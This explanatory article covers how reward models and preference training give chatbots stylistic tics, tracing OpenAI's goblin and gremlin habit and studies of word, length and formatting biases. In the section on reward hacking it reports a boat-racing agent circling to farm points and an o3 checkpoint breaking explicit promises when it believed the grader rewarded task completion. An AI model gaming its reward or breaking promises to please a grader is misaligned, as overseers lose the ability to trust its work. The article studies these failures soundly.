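# How reward models give chatbots unintended habits of style

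## Reward models and how they are used to train chatbots

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. To train a chatbot with a reward model, a company has the chatbot write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Much of the style that users recognise in chatbots, such as the friendly opening or the bulleted list, comes from this process.

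The process can also produce unintended habits. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The company's explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), starts from the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that someone asks a chatbot why a phone dies so quickly in the cold. A plain answer would be: "Cold slows the chemical reactions in the battery, so it delivers less power. The charge comes back when the phone warms up." A playful answer is the same except that its first sentence ends with "as if a gremlin were sitting on the fuel line", which adds no facts. Each stage of training changes how likely the chatbot is to give one answer or the other.

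### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because the first question could plausibly begin a list of questions. Given the question about the phone, a base model might produce a second forum user with the same complaint. The plain answer and the playful one are also possible continuations, each with some small probability. The model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, is called the policy.

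Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. Later chatbots built on the recipe for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and judge outputs, and the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning sets have since grown, and people write a smaller share of them. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million examples at this stage, most of them generated by other language models.

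Imitation is limited, however, because an example answer shows the model what to copy but not which of two acceptable answers is better, or what to avoid. If the fine-tuning set happens to contain mostly sober explanations, the model will usually give the plain answer and rarely the one with the gremlin, even though no one decided between them.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

That decision comes from comparisons, in which a labeller sees a prompt with several answers and marks which are better. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for prompts from a set of 33,000, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% in a separate group that produced none of it. Some of the disagreement is presumably carelessness, but some must be taste. Lambert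 describes this kind of training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert's example is a pair of chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no answer is the correct one, and the gremlin is a similar case.

The reward model learns to predict these verdicts. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers remove the last layer, the one that would choose the next token, and put in a small layer that outputs a single number, r. To connect the numbers with the verdicts they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

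P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A is playful and answer B is plain. If their scores are equal, the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 50%. That chance rises to 52.5% if A scores 0.1 higher, and to 73.1% if A scores 1 higher. At 52.5%, A would win 105 out of 200 comparisons instead of 100, a difference too small to notice while reading the answers.

Only differences count in this formula. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing until one knows what other answers to the same prompt get. (OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the contractors' own model answers averaged zero.)

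For each pair in training, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose the model scores the playful answer one point higher than the plain one. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the playful answer and 1.31 if the labeller picked the plain one, and the second result pushes the scores together much more strongly than the first pushes them apart. Over many pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted percentages match the observed ones. So if labellers choose the playful version 52.5% of the time, an ideally trained reward model scores it 0.1 points higher. The loss uses only the labeller's choice, so it is the same whether the labeller liked the gremlin or clicked on the longer answer out of habit.

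### Three ways to use the score

InstructGPT's developers used the score for reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and a training algorithm reinforces those that earn high rewards. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, called a rollout, which the reward model scores. An algorithm named PPO then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new rollouts from the updated policy. This stage used 31,000 prompts and needed no human judgments. The score applies to the whole answer, so in the simplest algorithms of this kind, a quirk of style gets the same credit as the content.

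This training greatly improved the quality of answers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had only been pretrained.

A reward model is only a rough guide, though, and developers do not want the policy to wander far in pursuit of its scores. They therefore subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise for an answer y to a prompt x is

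r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gave to it. The logarithm of π/π_SFT, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved. If the starting model gave the playful answer one time in ten and the plain one otherwise, and training made the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. The constant β sets the penalty per nat. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to raise its score. The penalty depends on how far the policy moved, not on whether it moved towards better explanations or more gremlins.

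Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The system generates n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The size of a difference in score hardly matters, because the playful answer beats the plain one whenever both are generated, whether it leads by 0.1 or 0.001. Rejection sampling, a related method, also fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Lambert notes that successful implementations have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

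Direct preference optimisation, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It uses the same kind of loss as above, but replaces r with β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the starting model. If the labeller chose the playful answer, training raises its probability relative to that of the plain one, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Lambert stresses that the method still fits a reward, which is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. A bias in the comparisons therefore still reaches the policy, as it does with a separate reward model.

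### Rewards from AI judges and automatic checks

Human judgments cost much more than a language model's, and much of the feedback used in training now comes from language models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. These picks replace human comparisons. More recently, developers have adopted rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, and an AI judge grades each answer against them.

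Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the answer contains exactly five artifacts, which is easy to check. Another is "informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity", which requires the judge to decide what counts as engaging. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. For style, the bias in AI data seems to be the worse problem, because disagreements among many contractors partly cancel out, while a single judge model with a slight bias applies it in every comparison.

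Automatic checks are the other newer source. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the code that the model wrote and counts the tests it passes. Tone does not affect the result. But these checks work only for tasks with a checkable result, so developers combine them with other signals. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

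ChatGPT's training is similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company's reward signals are meant to measure, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. An update in April 2025 added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The set of signals and their relative weights shape the chatbot's final behaviour, and OpenAI says each signal "has its quirks". The order of training stages has also become less fixed. Developers of leading models now go through many rounds of training, and some first train a group of specialist models and then teach a single model to match them all. A habit in the finished chatbot may therefore have a dozen possible sources.

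### Proxy reward, over-optimisation and reward hacking

All these numbers stand in for the quality they are supposed to measure, which is roughly whether the answer serves the person who asked. That quality is called the true reward, and the number that training maximises is called the proxy reward. Nobody has a formula for the true reward, so researchers estimate it with fresh human judgements or with tests they kept out of training.

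Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Training with a reward model works because, among the ordinary answers of a fine-tuned model, those with higher scores tend to be better. But training then shifts the model towards whatever scores highest, which includes both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. The optimiser uses only the score, so it reinforces both.

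Over-optimisation, which researchers have measured in some detail, is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has stopped rising or begun to fall. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy also gets high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

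The gremlin example shows how this can happen even when no single answer is bad. Many readers would enjoy the gremlin once. But the reward model scores each answer separately, so it gives the phone answer the same score whether the user is seeing a gremlin for the first time or the fortieth. The proxy therefore doesn't measure how repetition worsens the user's experience.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. A well-known early example comes from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon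 where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Saying that a system wants points, as one might of the boat, has a testable meaning for some newer models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after training on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling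 Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, through a narrow habit such as always skipping difficult tests, and that a reward-seeking model can behave well.

A style tic is a word or turn of phrase that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. A model can develop one without reasoning about graders. If answers that mention gremlins score slightly higher, each update makes the model slightly more likely to mention them, whether or not it contains any representation of a reward.

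## The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics. One of its safety researchers had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

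Both figures are relative. A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, whether it started out in 4 answers per million or 4 per hundred. OpenAI did not give the starting rates or say how much the frequency of rare words usually changes between models, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual the 52% rise was. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

### GPT-5.4 and the "Nerdy" personality

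The habit became hard to ignore with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. In a thread on the forum Hacker News titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported that the model had used the word "goblin" three times in four messages, including in "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast", and estimated that the word came up in over half of conversations. Another user said they saw "goblin" or "gremlin" about once an hour.

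OpenAI ran a second analysis and found that the creatures were especially common in ChatGPT's responses to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality. Each personality comes with a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The Nerdy prompt described an enthusiastic, playful mentor and included the line "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

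Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its rate per response was about 26.7 times the ChatGPT average (66.7/2.5). The other 97.5% of responses produced 33.3% of the mentions, or 0.34 times the average. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

The same shares imply a rough upper limit on how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin", a rate OpenAI did not publish. If no Nerdy response used the word more than once, 100 average ChatGPT responses contained at most 3.75 mentions, 2.5 of them from Nerdy, and outside Nerdy there was at most one mention per 78 responses. Repeats within a response would raise the limit somewhat. Even so, the claim in eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* that the tic was showing up in almost every user conversation can hardly be right for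 the average user.

Some users saw far more goblins than average. One commenter on the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, and it mentioned goblins. After the commenter told the model that this was welcome, it brought up goblins and tiny hats every other turn.

OpenAI took the concentration in Nerdy as evidence against a general internet fashion, because a fashion should have spread more evenly. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but not enough, since internet culture provides the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining on web text could have taught the model that "goblin" is a comic word for a nuisance, and later training could have made the model use it often.

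The concentration also doesn't show how much of the quirk came from the prompt and how much from training. A model told to be playful will use more playful words even if training never rewarded them, and OpenAI thought the prompt explained part of the quirk. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often than others.

### The audit of the rewards

Mentions of goblins seemed to become more common with each release, and OpenAI suspected that its training for following personality instructions was the cause. Its investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave answers with the creature words higher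 scores on average than answers to the same problem without them.

Comparing answers to the same task was a sensible precaution, because some tasks might both prompt mentions of goblins and earn high scores for unrelated reasons. In a comparison across tasks, that would look like a preference for goblins. In the example of the phone in the cold, the audit would compare the gremlin answer with the plain answer to the same question, not with an answer about tax law.

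The 76.2% is a share of datasets, however, so a dataset where creature answers led by 0.001 points counts as much as one where they led by a whole point. OpenAI did not publish the size of the uplift or the number of datasets. Sixteen out of 21 and 160 out of 210 both give 76.2%, but a reward that favored neither kind of answer would be much more likely to produce the first result by chance.

Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout than other answers, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. It is therefore unclear whether the reward favoured creatures themselves or a playful manner in which creatures were common. OpenAI's short version, "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", fits the first reading. Its longer description of the mechanism is closer to the second. In that description, the reward goes to playful style,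 and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.

If the reward overrated only goblins, removing that preference should fix the problem, but if it overrated a certain kind of whimsy, a model that stops mentioning goblins may start overusing another whimsical image. The investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A reward for whimsical imagery in general would explain that variety more easily than a reward for two particular words, though a model that has learned to write about goblins might also start mentioning trolls without being rewarded for it.

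### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the investigators tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

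Goblins can increase by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be heavily concentrated in Nerdy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they went from 390 to 1,170 per 100,000 answers with the prompt, and from 5 to 15 without it. Both rates would have tripled, so a user of the default personality would see three times as many goblins as before, but the rate with the Nerdy prompt would still be 78 times as high.

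OpenAI concluded from the parallel rise and the reward audit that the wider habit had transferred from Nerdy training. Transfer would produce such a rise, but so would a second cause acting on both conditions, such as another reward that favoured creatures everywhere. The audit is evidence against another such reward, because only one reward signal stood out.

Figures from actual use are harder to fit with a proportional rise, which would have increased mentions of goblins by similar percentages in every personality. According to PC Gamer's reading of a chart in OpenAI's post, mentions grew by far the most in "Nerdy" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% in "Quirky", 265% in "Friendly" and 64% in the default, and they fell in "Efficient" and "Professional".

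The gap may arise partly because the first comparison followed one model on training tasks as it was trained, while the chart compares two finished products answering users' questions. The prompts for the sober personalities may also have kept metaphors out. Still, the order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread mainly to answers with a similar tone, and much less to answers in general.

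Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, provides some evidence from outside OpenAI. It plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words by successive GPT models in its own traffic, and said the plot confirmed the phenomenon. In a statement quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena said it had given GPT-5.5 no instruction to avoid creatures. ChatGPT's personality settings presumably did not affect that traffic either, so the plot supports OpenAI's finding that the habit could appear without the Nerdy prompt.

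### GPT-5.5 and the instruction in Codex

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers, then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. Based on the shares given above, mentions of goblins would fall by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then saw them at the same rate as everyone else. Retiring the personality removed the instructions that most often brought the habit out, but it did not retrain the model.

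The rate rose again with GPT-5.5, which was released in April and never had a Nerdy personality. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded. This is the clearest sign that the cause lay in training as well as in the prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company traced the goblins to the reward.

Staff who searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in rollouts, some rollouts become fine-tuning examples, and the model trained on those examples produces the words more readily. The finding fits this description, but "many" is hard to interpret without a total or a comparison with older data, since any large fine-tuning set will contain some uses of these words, at least in fantasy stories.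 It is also unclear how much of the rise in GPT-5.5 came from the fine-tuning data and how much from further training on the reward.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The model had already been trained, so OpenAI added a line to its developer prompt, the instructions that Codex gives the model before the user's request. The public saw this line before any explanation of it, because OpenAI had posted the prompt on GitHub with the rest of the code for Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal.

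On 28 April, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, quoted the line. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to all other animals and creatures, with an exception for any that are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. An Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, adds that the rule appears twice in instructions more than 3,500 words long.

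Users soon posted examples of the behavior the rule was meant to stop. Barron Roth, a product manager at Google, shared a search of chat logs from agents running on GPT-5.5, which showed that at least one had used "goblin" repeatedly in a single day. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* notes that the model seemed to use the word roughly as a person might use "thingy". Roth counted more than 20 unprompted uses, including one in which the model called a flaw in some code a "classic little goblin", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to Roth that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction. Pash also told people who suspected a publicity stunt that it "really isn't a marketing gimmick".

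Before OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, people had proposed several other causes. Scott Alexander, a blogger, guessed that a couple of human raters had been very fond of goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had overweighted their feedback. Others suggested that the model had trained heavily on code, where engineers speak of "cursed" behaviour, or that the goblins were a deliberate watermark. A Hacker News user in pants2's thread thought such metaphors were efficient, because "gremlin" conveys hidden and unpredictable complexity in one word.

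*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports a small experiment whose results pointed away from the explanation OpenAI gave soon afterwards. Five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, were each asked several short questions ten times with the Codex prompt and ten times without it. Without the prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten when asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", while GPT-5.5 never did. When the models were asked what they would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure, goblins came up in 2 of 50 answers without the prompt and in none with it. The post took these results as evidence against an artefact of training on human feedback, which it expected to show up in these tests.

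That inference was too strong. The habit appeared mainly in metaphors, which don't fit in the one-word answers that most of the questions asked for. The samples were also small. If a model mentions a goblin in one answer out of 78, a set of ten answers will contain no goblins 88% of the time.

### The repairs

OpenAI made four changes:

- It retired the Nerdy personality, and with it the prompt under which most of the goblins appeared.
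- It removed the reward signal that favoured the creature words from training.
- It filtered training data that contained creature words.
- It added the instruction to Codex, for GPT-5.5 only, and published a command with which users can start Codex without it.

The company says that the investigation also left its researchers with new tools for auditing the behaviour of models.

The Codex instruction attracted most of the criticism. Forum commenters called it a superficial fix for a training process that its own developers poorly understood. PC Gamer called it a "band aid" and doubted that anyone had addressed the root cause. That is a fair description of the instruction, which was a stopgap for a model that was already finished. A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so anyone who removes the line gets the goblins back. But the criticism leaves out the rest of the repair, in which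 OpenAI changed the reward and the data for later models.

One commenter on Slashdot thought it unreasonable to ban "gremlin", an established technical term, because people have blamed gremlins for faulty machines since at least the Second World War. The instruction allows creatures that are relevant to the query, but a gremlin in a metaphor almost never is. Filtering the training data could also remove good examples. The finding about frogs suggests that the investigators checked how the model used a word before they counted it as a tic, but OpenAI does not describe how the filter treats a fairy tale or a question about pigeons.

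It is still unclear whether the deeper repairs worked. On the day the Codex instruction made news, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins" (Mother Jones, *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have said since whether the GPT-6 models kept the habit.

### Gaps in the explanation

It is unclear when the habit began. OpenAI says that it first clearly saw the pattern after GPT-5.1 but that it may have started earlier, and links to a Reddit thread about what ChatGPT calls people. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, from the end of April 2026, puts the first sightings at least a year earlier, about seven months before GPT-5.1. Calling a person a goblin is not quite the same habit as calling a software bug one, and a few early sightings may just be ordinary English.

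If it was the same habit, though, the Nerdy reward may have amplified something that was already there. OpenAI does not say when it began training with that reward, and its evidence for the reward's role comes from the analysis after GPT-5.4. The reward could also have caused the 175% rise in GPT-5.1, but the company does not show that it did. It also does not explain the overfamiliar manner that users had originally complained about.

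A more serious gap is that OpenAI reports no controlled experiment. The direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count how often each mentions goblins. Repeating a full training run would be very expensive, but a short run from a saved checkpoint might be enough. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if the resulting model never mentioned goblins, it would be unclear which change mattered.

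The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is circumstantial, but three findings support it. The habit was concentrated where the reward applied, the reward favoured the words, and the words became more common as training went on. None of the rival guesses accounts for all three. A guess based on code or on efficient metaphors, for instance, does not explain why a personality that produced 2.5% of the responses produced two thirds of the mentions of goblins.

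OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of reward it used. Mother Jones describes human evaluators who ranked the playful responses higher, but OpenAI mentions no human raters, only a reward signal designed to encourage the personality. That signal could have come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, or equally from an AI judge that graded answers against written criteria, perhaps the Nerdy prompt itself. If it was a reward model, the preference for goblins came from the labellers' choices or from what the model wrongly inferred from them. If it was an AI judge, the preference came from how a language model interpreted "playful use of language", and could have arisen without any person preferring the answers with goblins.

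## How a reward model comes to prefer a style

Labellers' taste, a reward model's wrong inference from their choices and an AI judge's reading of its instructions could each explain the preference for goblins. Researchers have looked for the same mechanisms behind other preferences, including those for words such as "nuanced", for long answers, for lists and for jargon. (A reward model "prefers" one answer to another, in the sense used here, if it gives it a higher score.)

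### Raters with a slight taste for certain words

The best-studied habit of style is the overuse of certain words in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. They found 21 words that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did.

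Pretraining alone does not seem to explain these words. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, but the words were far rarer in the preprints, news texts and Wikipedia articles that Juzek and Ward checked than in ChatGPT's abstracts. A collection of texts in different national varieties of English did not support another theory, that the words are common in the English of Nigeria and other countries where companies hire labellers. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which is too few to measure a word as rare as "delve", which appeared 0.58 times per million words even in the PubMed abstracts of 2020.

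A more direct test compares a model before and after its later training. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) did this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The base model and the finished chat model each continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the chat model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

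The base model wrote about 2.3 million words, so 0.6 per million is only one or two uses of "nuanced". The chat model used the word about a hundred times, too often to be an accident, but the estimated increase of more than 8,000% is very imprecise. Some words on the list also rose for reasons unrelated to taste. "Radar" rose because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the chat model stayed on topic.

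A more serious difficulty is that the chat model differs from the base model in more than preference training. Meta also fine-tuned it on example answers, trained it to use tools and added safety measures. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these steps is known to increase the use of particular words, so preference training is the most plausible cause. However, if an earlier chatbot wrote some of the example answers, the model could have learned that chatbot's overused words from them. Separating the effects of fine-tuning and preference training would require a copy of the model saved between the two stages.

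If preference training is the cause, people should prefer texts with these words. Juzek and Ward's first test of this, in the 2024 study, was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, the raters preferred the version without it, possibly because they recognised it as a chatbot's word. The abstracts with the overused words may also have been worse, because the researchers had made ChatGPT include words such as "surpasses" even where they didn't fit.

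The second experiment avoided forcing words into the text. Llama's chat model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too long or too short, along with any that contained the 21 notorious words. They scored each remaining version by adding up, for each word in it, how much more often the chat model used that word than the base model did. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score, replacing a couple whose lengths did not match. They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, where companies often hire labellers, and 90% were from Africa.

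In the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions, participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1, as in the invented example of the gremlin and the phone battery.

The result is weaker than it looks. The pairs were the most extreme of thousands of possible pairs, so the preference in an ordinary comparison is probably smaller. The usual significance test, which Juzek and Ward report as their main result, treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0% when it should test against 50%. Going by the published figures, the 52.4% preference is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance could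 easily produce.

Nearly half of the possible ratings were also missing from the analysis, mainly because 158 participants failed attention checks. Excluding such participants is normal in online studies, but it may have removed the people most swayed by impressive words. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried labellers use these words as a quick sign of quality. If so, the effect should be strongest among people who don't read carefully.

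"Nuanced" does not fit the explanation well. It had the largest increase between the base model and the chat model, yet participants chose the favoured-word version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. By 2025 people may have come to associate the word with chatbots, as they had with "delve", while Meta's labellers had not. Or "nuanced" may have become common for some reason other than labellers' taste.

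Other languages provide some indirect evidence. Juzek later compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text in 34 languages, and in 24 of them the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasise". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which summarises the work, points out that if the preference arose in later training on mostly English data, translations of the English favourites should appear in other languages. The finding fits that prediction, but it does little to show whether labellers liked the words in the first place. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from words to the "not X but Y" construction, and acknowledges that its data cannot establish the cause.

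### Styles that come with better answers

A reward model can also learn to prefer a style that its labellers do not care about. Suppose labellers compare many pairs of explanations, one playful and one plain, and always choose the clearer one. If the playful explanation is clearer in 60% of the pairs, perhaps because a better model wrote most of the playful ones, labellers will choose it 60% of the time.

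A reward model that could recognise clarity perfectly would not need playfulness to predict which answer people prefer. But clarity is harder to recognise than a playful detail such as a gremlin. A reward model that recognised only playfulness would predict best by scoring playful answers 0.41 points higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 60% chance that the playful answer is preferred. Real reward models presumably fall in between, learning some of what makes an answer good and using superficial features as a shortcut for the rest.

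Statisticians call such a relation a spurious correlation. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises work that traces a model's reliance on a superficial feature to two sources: comparisons that favour the feature on average, and a correlation between the feature and real quality. The raters' taste for "nuanced", if it exists, would be an example of the first, and the clear but playful explanations are an example of the second.

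Length was the first shortcut that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. In all three, longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones, yet the reward models' scores were strongly correlated with length (0.72 for one set of questions answered from the web). When the researchers balanced the lengths in that set, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little apart from length. They also trained a policy with a reward for length alone, and it did almost as well with simulated judges as one trained with the learned reward.

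Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found similar preferences for formatting. They took answers containing bold text, lists, emojis or links, removed only that feature, and had several models compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75% of the time. In a separate set of comparisons, human voters also favoured bold text and lists, though less strongly, but unlike GPT-4 they did not favour emojis or links.

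Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data can create such a preference. They removed every answer with a list from a set of comparisons, and a reward model trained on the rest was indifferent to lists, choosing them 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The 57.5% came from training on data without any bold text, so part of a preference can evidently come from something other than examples of the feature, such as the language model on which the reward model is built.

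The clearest comparison between reward models and people comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they made 100 counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. For jargon, GPT-4o rewrote an answer with more technical terms, then rewrote the result in simple language. In one example, a sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because both versions are rewrites, GPT-4o's own habits should affect them about equally.

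Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated skew and miscalibration for four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the answer with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage in which the model's choice differed from the human majority's.

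Reward models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at almost the same rate. The models preferred longer answers in 60.1% of pairs, but people did so in only 33.7%. The models preferred answers with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. The models were close to indifferent to jargon, and this counts as a bias only because people disliked it. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, so they predicted people's choices no better than chance.

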